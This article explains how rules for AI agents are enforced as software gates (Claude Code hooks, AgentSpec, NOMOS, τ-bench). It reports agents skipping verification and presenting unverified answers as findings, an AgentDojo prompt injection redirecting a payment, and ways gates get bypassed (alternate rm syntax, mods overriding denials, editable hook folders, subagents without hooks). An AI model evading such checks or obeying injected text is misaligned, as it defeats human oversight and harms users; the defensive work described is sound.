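# Turning Behavioural Rules for AI Agents into Mechanical Gates: Hooks, Required Artifacts and Launch Blocks

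## Rules in the prompt and checks in the code

A mechanical gate is software that blocks an AI agent's next step until a stated condition is met. For example, an airline can tell its booking agent in the prompt which tickets it must not cancel. It can also add code that checks each cancellation before it runs and blocks the forbidden ones, whatever the agent decides. Written rules are easy to add and can cover almost anything a person can put into words, but an agent can skip them. A gate works even if the agent overlooks the rule, but it can only test conditions that software can look up.

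### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives an example that starts with a request to fix some failing tests. The model outputs a request to run the tests, and the software around it runs them and returns three failures. The model then requests two files and receives their contents. It edits one file and reruns the tests, which now pass. Its last message contains only text, which ends the loop because it requests no action. *Agent Loop*, a guide to the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes the same cycle.

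The model in that session produces a tool call, a structured request that consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as `cancel_reservation` with a reservation number. The harness, the software around the model, supplies the model with text, receives the tool call, and executes or refuses it, so the model never accesses a file directly. If the harness refuses the call, the model gets a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

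A rule can sit in the text that the harness feeds to the model or in the code that handles the model's calls. Claude Code loads a project's standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. Anthropic describes such instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". The model reads them and tries to follow them, but strict compliance isn't guaranteed. It chooses its next action based on these instructions together with the rest of its context, including the user's requests and the output of every tool so far.

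A rule in the prompt can fail in ordinary ways. Anthropic warns that instruction files of more than 200 lines may reduce adherence, and that when two rules conflict the model may pick one arbitrarily. In a long session, the harness also replaces older messages with a summary, which can drop an instruction the user gave early on. A model can break a rule without objecting to it, by overlooking it or concluding that it doesn't apply this time.

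### Rule, prompt gate and hook

In April 2026 the software developer Jesse Vincent distinguished three ways of stating the same demand. One of his agents had a rule to verify claims with web research before asserting them. When Vincent asked it whether books on audience assessment existed, the agent answered from its training data without running a search and presented the answer as a finding. By the agent's own account, the rule had left it room to skip the search because the answer already felt solid enough.

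In the rewritten version, an agent about to make a claim about what exists must first search the web and have "URLs in hand". Until then, it may offer the claim only as something it believes from training. This replaces the question "did I verify this?", to which a model can easily answer yes without having done anything, with "do I have URLs?", which has a factual answer.

Vincent called the rewritten version a gate and compared it to a pedestrian's drill of looking left, right and left again before stepping off the kerb. He reports that such gates work very well, but he bases this on his experience as a practitioner, not on measurement. The agent itself supplied the explanation of why they work, and its explanation is weak evidence about what happens inside a model.

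His gate is also still text in the prompt. The model reads the condition, decides whether it holds, and continues or stops. If the model forgets to check, nothing prevents it from continuing. "Prompt gate" is a safer name, because it reserves "gate" for a check in software.

Vincent's remaining term, the hook, is the only one of the three that gives the model no choice about whether a check runs. Anthropic defines hooks as shell commands that Claude Code runs at specific points in its operation, so that certain actions always happen "rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run them". A hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name and arguments, and it can cancel the call and send back a reason.

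The model still chooses what to try after a refusal. Also, not every hook is a gate. Anthropic's examples include one that reformats a file after each edit and another that sends a desktop notification, and neither refuses anything. Vincent's example also shows how much a rule can change when it moves into code. His rule governs claims the agent makes in its answers, which are not tool calls, so a hook that runs before tool calls would never check them. A hook that runs when the agent tries to finish could check whether the answer contains URLs, but not whether the pages behind them support the claim.

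### An airline desk for testing agents

A simulated airline booking desk makes these differences easier to see, and researchers have used it to measure what gates do. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced this desk and a retail one as tests for customer-service agents. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) revised both and added a telecom desk, where the simulated customer also has tools and can, for instance, switch a phone's airplane mode on or off.

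In the airline setting, the agent gets a written policy in its prompt and tools that read and change a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Another language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see. Across the 50 tasks, the customer asks for bookings, changes, cancellations and compensation, and the policy forbids some of these requests.

The benchmark scores agents mainly on the end state. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes together allow only one outcome, and the benchmark compares the final database with that outcome. This avoids the need for a judge to assess the conversation, but they point out that it can miss policy violations. The policy requires an explicit yes from the customer before any consequential change, yet an agent that makes the right change without asking still passes.

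One success says little about an agent that will serve thousands of customers, so Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that k independent runs of the same task all succeed. If a task has n runs and c of them succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks,

where C(a, b) counts the ways of choosing b items from a. Take a task that succeeds in four runs out of five. There are ten ways to pick three of the five runs, and in four of them all three are successes, so pass^3 is 0.4. The older measure pass@k, which asks for at least one success in k tries, would give the same task a perfect score. That suits a programmer who can test several candidate solutions and keep the one that works. It doesn't suit an airline, whose agent acts once per customer.

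Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, five times on each of the fifty airline tasks without gates. It succeeded in 29.6% of runs, but pass^5, the share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs, was only 8.0%, or four tasks. If every task had been equally likely to succeed, pass^5 would have been about 0.2%, so the model was dependable on a handful of tasks and failed some or all of its runs on the rest.

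The written policy is worth keeping in the prompt. When Yao and colleagues deleted it, the airline score of gpt-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On the retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, its score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Those are 2024 models and the scores are out of date, but the contrast still shows that instructions matter most where the model couldn't have guessed the rule.

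### Actions, tools and rules

Whether a rule is worth a gate depends partly on whether the action it governs can be undone. An action is reversible if a later action can restore the earlier state with acceptable effort and expense, and irreversible otherwise. Correcting a passenger's name is reversible, because the same tool can put the old name back. Cancelling a reservation is irreversible, because the desk has no tool to reinstate it and a new booking depends on the seats and prices then available. Adding a checked bag is also irreversible, because the policy lets customers add bags but not remove them. Deleting a database, as an agent did at the software company PocketOS, is irreversible unless a backup survives. A check that runs after an irreversible action can report the damage but not undo it, so the check has to run before the action.

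Reddy and colleagues call a tool policy-permissive if it executes any well-formed call, including one that the written policy forbids. The airline's cancellation tool is policy-permissive, and the policy states that the tool does not check the cancellation rules. A self-enforcing tool refuses the forbidden call and returns an error. For example, if the agent tries to pay with a card that isn't in the customer's profile, the booking tool returns an error that the payment method was not found and changes nothing.

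Reddy and colleagues worry most that permissive tools fail silently. A wrongful cancellation raises no error, the agent may report the job done, and an operator who reads the transcript sees a successful conversation even though the database is wrong. A self-enforcing tool makes the same mistake fail visibly, so the agent can react to it.

A single tool can enforce some rules and not others. Yao and colleagues print the code of the tool that exchanges items in a delivered retail order. It checks that the order exists and has been delivered, that the replacement items are in stock, and that a gift card has enough money on it. It does not check that the customer agreed to the exchange, although the tool's description requires the agent to ask. It is therefore more precise to specify which rules a tool enforces than to classify the whole tool as enforcing or not.

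The last property is one of the rule itself, which is state-decidable when software can compute a breach from the proposed call and the recorded state, without judgement. The airline forbids any change in the number of passengers on a reservation, and a program can check this by comparing the number of names in the proposed update with the number on file. The same policy's rule against subjective recommendations is not state-decidable, because a program cannot determine from the database whether a sentence is a subjective recommendation.

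For state-decidable rules, Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the database state, and returns "allow" or "reject". The function calls no model and writes nothing. It gives the same answer for the same inputs, however persuasive the customer has been.

Code can check only part of many real rules, including the cancellation rule. Once a passenger has flown any part of the trip, the agent can't cancel it. Otherwise, the agent may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. Most of this information is in the database, but the insurance covers health and weather, and the customer gives the reason in conversation. A gate can therefore confirm that the customer bought insurance but not that the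 customer is ill.

### Older forms of the idea

Computer security faced a version of this problem half a century ago. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on shared computers whose users were not all cleared for everything the machine held. Existing controls contained accidents and errors, but a hostile user allowed to write programs could subvert the operating system those controls depended on. The remedy associated with his study is the reference monitor, a component that must check every attempt by a program to reach data, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. In an agent system, the model is in the position of the untrusted program, and the harness is the natural place for the reference monitor.

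Anderson also saw little chance of making a system secure by retrofit, which is a concern for anyone adding a gate to a tool someone else wrote.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes complete mediation among its design principles, meaning that the system must check every access to every object for authority. This is easy to get wrong with agents. Anthropic cautions that a hook that watches only Claude Code's file-editing tools will miss a shell command that rewrites a file.

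Donald Norman's forcing function, from the design of everyday objects, is a milder precedent. It is a constraint that stops a person from going on to the next step after missing an earlier one, such as the interlock that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. The interlock is for a cook who is distracted or in a hurry, and it can be much simpler than a reference monitor because nobody is trying to defeat it. How strong an agent's gate needs to be likewise depends on how the model breaks the rule. An interlock is enough if the model misses a rule by mistake, but a model that searches for a way around the rule requires something closer to Anderson's monitor.

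Developers and researchers disagree about how to enforce a rule like the airline's cancellation policy. Some would enforce it in code, with a gate between the model and the tool. Others would write better instructions, because they think many lapses come from vague, overlong or badly placed ones, and that many rules will never reduce to a database lookup. Some would have a second model or a person review the proposed cancellation in context. Others would change the cancellation function itself so that it rejects whatever the policy forbids, which would make a separate gate unnecessary.

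## The case for enforcement: blocking tool calls before they run

Advocates of enforcement start with steps that a developer can identify as wrong before the agent runs. An airline's agent should never cancel a trip that the passenger has partly flown, and a coding agent should never wipe the production database. Advocates want software to block these calls, because instructing the model only makes them less likely. Crosley, in *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, describes hooks as a deterministic shell around the model and calls their enforcement "real, not cosmetic". Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, part of the documentation for Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems, argues that without hooks a developer who wants better behaviour can only rewrite the prompt.

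The argument gains force when an agent meets the same rule many times. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agent keeps a rule on 98% of occasions, that one run contains 50 such occasions, and that the lapses are independent. The chance that it keeps the rule throughout the run is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36,

so about 64% of runs contain at least one breach. If better instructions halved the lapse rate to 1%, two runs in five would still contain a breach. To keep 95% of runs clean, the agent would have to follow the rule on about 99.9% of occasions.

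The independence assumption matters a lot. An agent that broke the rule on every occasion in 2% of runs, and never in the others, would also average 98% compliance, but 98% of its runs would be clean. Real agents probably fall between these two cases, since gpt-4o-mini's successes on the airline tasks were concentrated in a few of them. In both cases the expected number of breaches is one per run (50 × 0.02), and for irreversible actions that number matters more than how the breaches are spread across runs.

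A gate applies the same check to every tool call, so random lapses don't accumulate. But if the check misses one way of writing a forbidden command, it will miss it every time.

### From proposed call to refusal

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* follows one blocked command through Claude Code. The model proposes using the Bash tool to run the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. Before running the command, the harness raises a `PreToolUse` event and looks for hooks registered for it.

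Each registration can have a matcher, which selects tools by name, and an `if` condition, which also checks the arguments. Here the matcher is `Bash` and the condition is `Bash(rm *)`, so a command such as `npm test` doesn't start the script. The deletion satisfies both, so the harness starts the script and sends it a structured description of the call, with the tool's name, its arguments, the working directory and the current permission mode. The script finds `rm -rf` in the command and prints the decision "deny" with a reason. The harness then cancels the call before the command reaches the shell and shows the model the reason.

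A `PreToolUse` hook can return one of four decisions. "Deny" cancels the call, "ask" shows the user the normal permission prompt, and "allow" skips that prompt. "Defer" works only in non-interactive runs, where it ends the turn but preserves the call so that a surrounding program can collect input and resume. If the hook finishes without printing a decision, the call still goes through the ordinary permission checks.

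A simpler hook can signal its decision through its exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Code 0 means no objection. Code 2 blocks the call, and whatever the script wrote to its error output becomes the stated reason for the block. Any other code normally counts as an error in the hook, and the call goes ahead. Programmers can easily get this wrong because 1 is the conventional Unix code for failure. Anthropic warns that a hook meant to enforce a policy should exit with 2.

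The reference lists 33 events, and many of them can't block anything. The most useful ones for gates, with two that can't block for contrast, are these:

| Event | When it fires | Effect of exit code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `PreToolUse` | Before a tool call | Blocks the call |
| `PostToolUse` | After a tool call succeeds | Shows the model a message; the tool has already run |
| `UserPromptSubmit` | When a prompt arrives | Blocks the prompt |
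| `Stop` | When the model finishes responding | Makes the model continue |
| `TaskCompleted` | When the agent marks a task complete | Prevents the marking |
| `ConfigChange` | When a settings file changes mid-session | Keeps the change from taking effect, except for managed policy |
| `SessionStart` | When a session begins or resumes | Shows the user a message; the session continues |

A `PreToolUse` hook can refuse the same call indefinitely, but Claude Code overrides a `Stop` hook after eight consecutive blocks with no tool call in between, unless the developer raises the limit. This limit keeps the agent from getting stuck in a loop when it can't meet the hook's condition. `Stop` hooks are mostly useful for checking finished work, including whether the agent has produced a required file.

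### The gate as a function

Let t be the tool's name, a its arguments and s the recorded state when the agent proposes the call. If the gate that Reddy and colleagues define can also answer "ask", which hands the decision to a person, it becomes

g(t, a, s) ∈ {allow, ask, deny}.

Let F be the set of combinations (t, a, s) that the policy forbids. The gate covers the policy if it returns "deny" for every member of F. A false block is a "deny" for a combination outside F. A gate that denies everything covers every policy, so a useful gate also has to keep false blocks rare.

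Advocates want a guarantee that no forbidden call executes. They get it if the gate covers F, the harness sends every call through the gate and enforces its decision, and the state that the gate read still holds when the tool runs. None of these conditions involves the model, so the guarantee holds however weak or confused the model is.

Each condition can fail in practice, and state is one example. Claude Code gives every hook the path to a transcript of the conversation, which a gate could search for the user's approval of a purchase. But the harness writes that file asynchronously, and Anthropic warns that it may not yet contain the latest messages. A gate that relied on the transcript could refuse a purchase the user had just approved, or allow one for which the user had just withdrawn approval.

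### Which decision wins

Several hooks can apply to the same tool, so a harness needs a rule for combining their decisions. Claude Code runs all matching hooks in parallel, waits for them to finish and applies the most restrictive decision, in the order deny, defer, ask, allow. One hook therefore can't allow a call that another has denied. A denial also doesn't stop the other hooks from running, so a hook that logs every command will still log a deletion that another hook blocks.

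Hooks run before Claude Code checks the user's permission mode, so a "deny" holds even in a session started with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. An "allow" skips the ordinary prompt but doesn't override rules in the settings that deny a call or require asking the user. A hook that approves calls still removes a prompt the user would otherwise have seen, so Crosley's conclusion that hooks can tighten policy but never weaken it is slightly too strong, though it is right about deny rules. Anthropic advises keeping the matcher on auto-approving hooks as narrow as possible, since an empty matcher would approve every permission prompt, including those for file writes and shell commands.

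A mod is a plugin that runs JavaScript functions inside Claude Code's own process. Anthropic says that a mod can override a `PreToolUse` hook's "deny" and approve the call if the machine has no managed settings (those an administrator controls) and the session has no Team or Enterprise login. A company that relies on hooks for enforcement therefore has reason to use managed settings, which also prevent users from switching off the company's hooks in their own or the project's settings.

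In Azure SRE Agent, "allow" has much more power. A hook that returns it skips all the later checks and overrides even a global policy that denies the tool, whereas "no objection" leaves those checks in place. Microsoft logs every override and tells customers to let only trusted administrators write hooks. Adding a hook on this system can make an agent less restricted, so reviewers can't assume a new hook is safe.

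Azure also runs its hooks one after another, and a "deny" or "ask" ends the chain. If the logging hook comes after the hook that denies a call, that call is not logged. Microsoft warns against treating a hook in the last tier as a backstop, because an earlier hook can prevent it from running.

It matters just as much whether hooks cover the subagents that a main agent starts for part of a job. In Claude Code, hooks from settings files also fire for a subagent's tool calls. In Azure, hooks configured on the main agent check the launch of a child agent, but the child doesn't inherit them. A main agent that can't run a command itself might therefore start a child that can, unless the administrator has also registered the hook globally or on the child. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation addresses this problem.

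### Other ways to answer a proposed call

A refusal wastes less of the agent's work if it comes with feedback on what to do instead. Strands Agents defines five outcomes for a tool call. "Proceed" runs the call, "deny" blocks it, "guide" cancels it and returns feedback so the model can try again, "confirm" pauses for a person's approval, and "transform" changes the call before it runs. In its examples, a guard denies access to a production database, and a validator cancels an email without a subject line and returns feedback to add one. Another handler removes US social security numbers from an outgoing email before it is sent.

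Strands evaluates handlers in the order the developer registered them and skips the rest after a "deny". If several handlers return "guide", the model gets all their feedback in one message, so it can address the problems together. Strands sets no limit on retries after it guides a model's response, so a handler that always returns "guide" can keep an agent retrying indefinitely. The developer has to count the attempts and eventually deny.

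Strands Agents' *Steering* describes a narrower set of actions for handlers that redirect the agent: proceed, guide and confirm. The Strands documentation for an experimental version calls the pause for confirmation "interrupt". Oracle's *Steering* also uses proceed, guide and interrupt, but its "guide" lets the call run and adds a note for the agent, and its "interrupt" blocks the call. A developer who moved a rule from Strands to Oracle and kept the word "guide" would allow a call that Strands would have blocked.

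| Toolkit | Run the call | Run it with a change or a note | Refuse it | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | allow | rewritten input, added context | deny | ask |
| Strands Agents | proceed | transform | deny, guide | confirm |
| Azure SRE Agent | no objection, allow | added context | deny, reject | ask |
| Oracle | proceed | guide | interrupt | none |

An Azure hook can refuse a call in two ways. "Deny" is final, while "reject" blocks the call with a reason, but the user can still approve it if a later hook returns "ask". Dapr's *Hooks and Human-in-the-Loop* describes how a hook in version 1.18 can instead skip the tool and return a cached result. This suits a repeated lookup, but with a cancellation, the agent could receive confirmation of something that didn't happen.

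### AgentSpec: a language for rules

The hooks so far are ordinary programs, and reading one takes a programmer. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, proposed a small language that states each rule in a fixed form. A rule names a trigger, the conditions to check and the enforcement to apply. Their opening example concerns an agent that can send money:

```text
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
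check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before the agent makes a transfer, the system checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If not, it asks the user to confirm.

Formally, a rule is a triple r = (η, P, E), where η is the triggering event, P a set of predicates and E a sequence of enforcements. The agent's history is a trajectory, a chain of states and actions:

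τ = s₀ → s₁ → … → sᵢ.

Each predicate p takes the user's instruction u and the trajectory τ and returns true or false. An agent violates the rule when η occurs and p(u, τ) is true for every p in P. The predicates therefore describe the dangerous situation.

The trajectory is the state s in the gate function above. It can hold facts that the current database lacks, such as whether the agent has already looked up an account. The user's instruction is also an input, so a predicate could compare the amount in a proposed transfer with the amount the user asked for. Someone still has to write the predicates in Python, and a line such as `!is_to_family_member` is only as reliable as the function it calls.

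AgentSpec can enforce a rule by stopping the agent, asking the user, running a predefined action, or telling the model which rule it violated and having it reconsider. Only stopping the agent is a plain refusal, and having the model reconsider returns the decision to the model. Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec into LangChain, a widely used toolkit for agents, by intercepting the function that carries out each step.

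The AgentSpec paper tested handwritten rules on three kinds of agent. The first wrote and ran Python code in response to 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The paper reports that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions, but the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, where inspection showed that the agent hadn't written the flaw the instruction asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%.

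The average also includes one weak category, side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak information through indirect signs such as timing. The rules caught only 3 of 25 programs with these vulnerabilities.

The researchers, acting as the user, then inspected the flagged programs. They judged 58 of the 333 harmless and let them run, including all 24 in the "unsafe deserialization" category, so about 83% of the interventions were warranted. Under "ask" enforcement, the other 17% only took up a person's attention, but "stop" would have wrongly blocked them.

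The results for a simulated household robot look clearer. Without AgentSpec, the robot completed between 0% and 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With it, the robot completed none in any of the ten categories. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%. With the rules active, self-driving software complied with the law in every run of eight law-breaking scenarios. Many of these rules change how the car drives instead of refusing an action. For example, one increases the following and yielding distances when the vehicle ahead is within ten metres.

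These results support the advocates' claim as they usually make it. Wang and colleagues wrote rules from descriptions of known risks and showed that software could then block most of those risks. The experiments are much less informative about hazards nobody had described. Some rules did cover many scenarios, and a single rule about pouring liquids prevented 96 risky ones.

Wang and colleagues also asked o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write the rules. Its rules stopped 87% of the risky code and prevented law-breaking in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, they report 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall and 95.56% of risky cases stopped. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so the last two figures should match, and it isn't clear whether the rules mainly missed hazards or mainly blocked harmless tasks. Their examples include both kinds of error. One rule missed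 the danger of heating a kettle full of wine, and another banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant.

Gates of this kind add little delay. Checking the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds on average for the code agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot. A rule that waits for a person or another model also adds the time they take to respond.

### A hook for a production folder

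Suppose a project keeps its live configuration in `deploy/production`, and the team wants Claude Code to read those files but never edit them. This Python script checks each proposed edit:

```python
#!/usr/bin/env python3
import json, os, sys
from pathlib import Path

try:
    call = json.load(sys.stdin)
    root = Path(os.environ["CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR"])
    protected = (root / "deploy" / "production").resolve()
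    target = Path(call["cwd"]) / call["tool_input"]["file_path"]
    forbidden = target.resolve().is_relative_to(protected)
except Exception as error:
    print(f"Blocked: path check failed ({error})", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)

if forbidden:
    print("Blocked: deploy/production is read-only. "
          "Describe the change for a person to make.", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)

sys.exit(0)
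```

The team saves it as `.claude/hooks/protect_production.py` and registers it in the project's settings:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Edit|Write",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "python3",
        "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/protect_production.py"],
        "timeout": 10,
        "onFailure": "block"
      }]
    }]
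  }
}
```

If the agent tries to edit `deploy/production/api.yaml`, the script computes the full path, finds that it is inside the protected folder and exits with code 2. The model receives the message about describing the change, so it has a useful next step.

The script calls `resolve()` because the same path can be written in several ways. A search for the text `deploy/production` would miss `deploy/staging/../production/api.yaml`, but `resolve()` converts that path to its real location. The script also compares whole folder names rather than just the opening characters, so it doesn't wrongly block `deploy/production-notes.md`.

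The hook still has gaps. Its matcher names only two tools, so it doesn't cover `NotebookEdit` or a shell command that overwrites the file. On a disk that ignores letter case, `deploy/Production` leads to the same folder but doesn't match the path the hook checks for. When the agent moves into a Git worktree (an extra working copy of the project), `CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR` still points to the original copy, so the hook doesn't protect the worktree's production folder.

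The agent may also be able to edit the folder that holds the script. Anderson's reference monitor had to resist tampering, and a hook needs the same protection. The team could add `.claude` to the protected paths or have an administrator install the hook through managed settings, with the script stored somewhere the agent can't write.

### When the gate itself fails

A gate fails open if the call proceeds when the gate breaks or lacks information it needs. It fails closed if the harness blocks the call instead.

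Critics of enforcement can argue that a hook blocks a step only while it works, since a hook is a program that can crash, hang or never start. If a command hook fails in any of these ways in Claude Code, the call normally continues. After ten minutes by default, the harness discards a hung hook's output and passes the call to the ordinary permission checks. Anthropic tells developers, "don't count on a stalled hook to act as a gate".

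Advocates reply that developers can choose what happens when a hook fails. Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code has accepted the `onFailure` setting used above, which blocks the call if the hook can't start, times out, returns invalid output or exits with an unexpected code. Azure has a similar setting, `failMode`, which also defaults to letting the call through. Microsoft recommends "block" for security-critical hooks, because otherwise a crash silently removes the guardrail. Strands defaults to raising an error that ends the agent's run, which its documentation calls the safest choice. Developers can instead choose to deny only that call or let it proceed.

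If a checker fails closed, a fault in it stops every call it covers. That is acceptable for edits to a production folder, but not for a hook that only writes a log. Claude Code ignores `onFailure` on `Stop` hooks because blocking there would send the model back to work on a problem it can't fix.

A fail-open gate can still help if its failures are random. In the earlier illustration, suppose the hook also failed on 1% of occasions, independently of the model's lapses. A breach would then require both failures at once, which would happen on 0.02% of occasions, and about 99% of runs would be clean. But a mistyped file path makes the hook fail on every call, which brings the share of clean runs back to 36%. To test a hook set to block on failure, Anthropic suggests leaving its script missing and asking the agent to run a harmless command such as `ls`. If Claude Code doesn't block the command,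 the setting isn't working.

A failure setting doesn't help if the hook never runs, because there is no failure to trigger it. In Claude Code, a hook without a matcher runs for every tool, but in Azure a `PreToolUse` hook without a matcher runs for none, and Azure saves it without a warning. Azure also lets a model judge a call in place of a script, but the model must return its verdict in a field named `ok`. If it returns "block" in the older `decision` field, which scripts may still use, the call goes ahead. Developers can catch mistakes like these by attempting a forbidden call and checking that the harness blocks it.

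A working gate may also encounter a case that isn't on its list, and the outcome then depends on whether the list names what is allowed or what is forbidden. AgentSpec's rule on pouring lists the objects that may get wet and stops the robot for anything else, so it fails closed on an unfamiliar object. A list of forbidden commands fails open, because a command written in a way the list doesn't cover will run. Microsoft publishes a script that looks for `rm -rf` and warns that `rm -r -f`, an alias or an equivalent call through another tool would get past it. The script catches honest mistakes but is "not a security boundary", and Microsoft points customers to its tool access policies and run modes for rules that must not be bypassed.

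Anthropic similarly calls the `if` condition best-effort and recommends Claude Code's permission system for a hard allow or deny. The advocates' promise is therefore easier to keep for a tool with a few structured arguments, such as the airline's cancellation tool with its reservation number, than for a shell, where there are many ways to write the same deletion.

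## Required artifacts and launch blocks

The hook on `deploy/production` only had to check the proposed edit. Rules about process, such as "Run the tests before you commit", are harder to check because the proposed commit looks the same whether or not the agent ran any tests.

To enforce such a rule, a developer picks something the earlier step produces, such as the exit code from a test run, a plan, or a customer's reply to a question. The gate blocks the later step until this required artifact exists and passes a check, so "test first" becomes "no commit without a record of a passing test run on this code". In the gate function g(t, a, s), the artifact is part of the state s.

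A gate's condition never quite matches the rule it replaces. People write "plan before you run" to make an agent think, but a gate can only require a file. Some rules, such as "consider the simpler explanation first", may produce nothing worth checking.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a written policy into a gate with two types of rule. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while a condition holds, and a "precondition" blocks it until a condition holds. If the gate lacks the relevant fact, a forbidden rule fails open, allowing the call, and a precondition fails closed, blocking it. A required artifact is a precondition, so a missing record stops the step by default.

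### Who produced the evidence

The harness handles every tool call and its result, so it can keep its own record of what the agent has done. The retail policy in τ²-Bench tells the agent to authenticate each customer at the start by finding their user ID from an email address, or from a name and zip code. The gate that Yu and colleagues compiled from this policy blocks ten tools, including cancellations, returns and order lookups, until the agent has authenticated the customer. The gate can't block the two tools that find a user ID, because the agent needs them to authenticate the customer. The harness's record of a successful lookup is strong evidence, because the agent can produce it only by making a call that succeeds. But the record doesn't show how the agent used the result. For example, a record that the agent opened a file shows that the contents reached the model, but not that they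 influenced its decision.

Plans, analyses and explanations exist only if the agent writes them. cybertronai's *Agent Infrastructure* describes a workspace where coding agents run research experiments. Each experiment must produce one file with the raw numbers, configuration and computing environment details, and another with the hypothesis and analysis, so a reader can check the numbers separately from the interpretation. Another rule requires the random seed, software versions, commit and baseline results.

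A program could check that all these fields are present and that the commit exists, but it couldn't determine from the file alone whether the numbers came from a run. The harness can solve this by writing the results file itself when the run ends, leaving only the interpretation to the agent. In this workspace, the two-file procedure is still an instruction. None of the workspace's three hooks checks for the files, and the "skill" that cybertronai says enforces the procedure is a text file that the agent reads.

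An agent can request a token from a person or another system but can't make one. Examples include a manager's budget approval and a test result signed by a build server. These tokens suit decisions that aren't the agent's to make. They show that someone with authority agreed, though possibly without reading the details.

### Facts, claims and confirmations

The NOMOS gate takes facts only from the fields of real tool results and the user's own messages. Yu and colleagues exclude the agent's statements because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants fake instructions in something the agent will read.

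One of their cases comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. The file contains a message, supposedly from the user, that tells the agent to send money to the attacker's account first. The agent proposed the transfer, but the gate refused it because the user had not named the recipient and the recipient did not appear in the account's transaction history.

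If the gate had accepted the agent's word, the attacker could have added a sentence saying that the user had approved the payment. Yu and colleagues tested attacks like this, which claimed that the account holder had requested the change and that the payee was already known. None achieved the attacker's goal, but in 4.9% of these cases the agent diverted a payment to someone already in the history, which the policy allows. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves and describe the test as internal.

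Excluding the agent's claims can also block legitimate actions. In the case above, the gate also blocks payment of the genuine bill, because its account number appears only in the file. The gate also treats all structured data as reliable, so an attacker who sent the user a small payment might then appear in the transaction history as a known counterparty. AgentDojo's attacks can't create transactions, so the experiments didn't test this. Yu and colleagues recommend that policies narrow such exemptions, for example by counting only outgoing payments or by asking the user to confirm.

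Without a limit, one "yes" from the user could authorise any number of changes. On the airline desk, each yes therefore covers only the next write the gate admits, and it is used up even if the tool then fails. In one run, the customer confirmed a booking, but the booking tool rejected the agent's first call because of a formatting error. The agent tried the same booking again without asking, and the gate blocked it. The agent could have asked the customer for another yes, but it apologised for a "system restriction" and transferred the customer to a human.

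Yu and colleagues defend the refusal by arguing that an agent that retries on its own can drift arbitrarily far from what the user approved. This is a sound reason to distrust retries in general, but here the booking was the same and the customer had already agreed to it. A gate could instead store the exact arguments the customer approved and allow one more attempt with them if the first changed nothing. This would require reliable evidence that nothing had changed, such as a clear validation error rather than a timeout.

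The single-use rule can also refuse calls in successful runs. In a replay of old transcripts, the gate would have refused five of the six calls to one tool in those runs, mostly because an earlier write had used up the confirmation. Some of those refusals may have been right, since the benchmark can pass an agent that never asked for confirmation. Whether a refusal is right depends on whether a customer who says yes to a list of three changes has confirmed one action or all three, and a developer has to decide this before writing the gate.

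### Binding, expiry and the checker

A gate that checks only whether the user requested something can allow an action they never requested. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, the compiled gate allowed the agent to create a calendar event if the user had requested any action. In one case, the user had asked for an email, and an injected instruction told the agent to create a calendar event. The email request satisfied the gate, so the agent was able to create the event. The gate was looser than the written policy it came from, which required the user to have requested the event's title and participants.

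A hash is the usual way to tie evidence to one exact file or version of the code. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single byte of the file changes the string, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same string. Git identifies each commit by a hash that covers the project's files and history, so a test record that includes a commit's hash applies only to that version of the code.

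A command-line tool called *prereg* uses hashes to freeze research plans before an experiment. It first rejects any plan with uncommitted changes. It then hashes the whole file and stores the hash with the commit, the time and a statement of how much the researcher has already seen. It makes the plan read-only, and its Claude Code plugin adds a hook that blocks edits to it. Changing even one byte changes the hash, so the tool also stops Git from converting the file's line endings, which would make an untouched plan look altered on another computer.

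The agent must put any later change to the plan in a separate amendment, which identifies the document it amends by its hash and states what results the agent had already seen. If the project keeps a ledger of its runs, *prereg* checks that statement against the ledger and rejects any amendment that discloses less than the ledger records.

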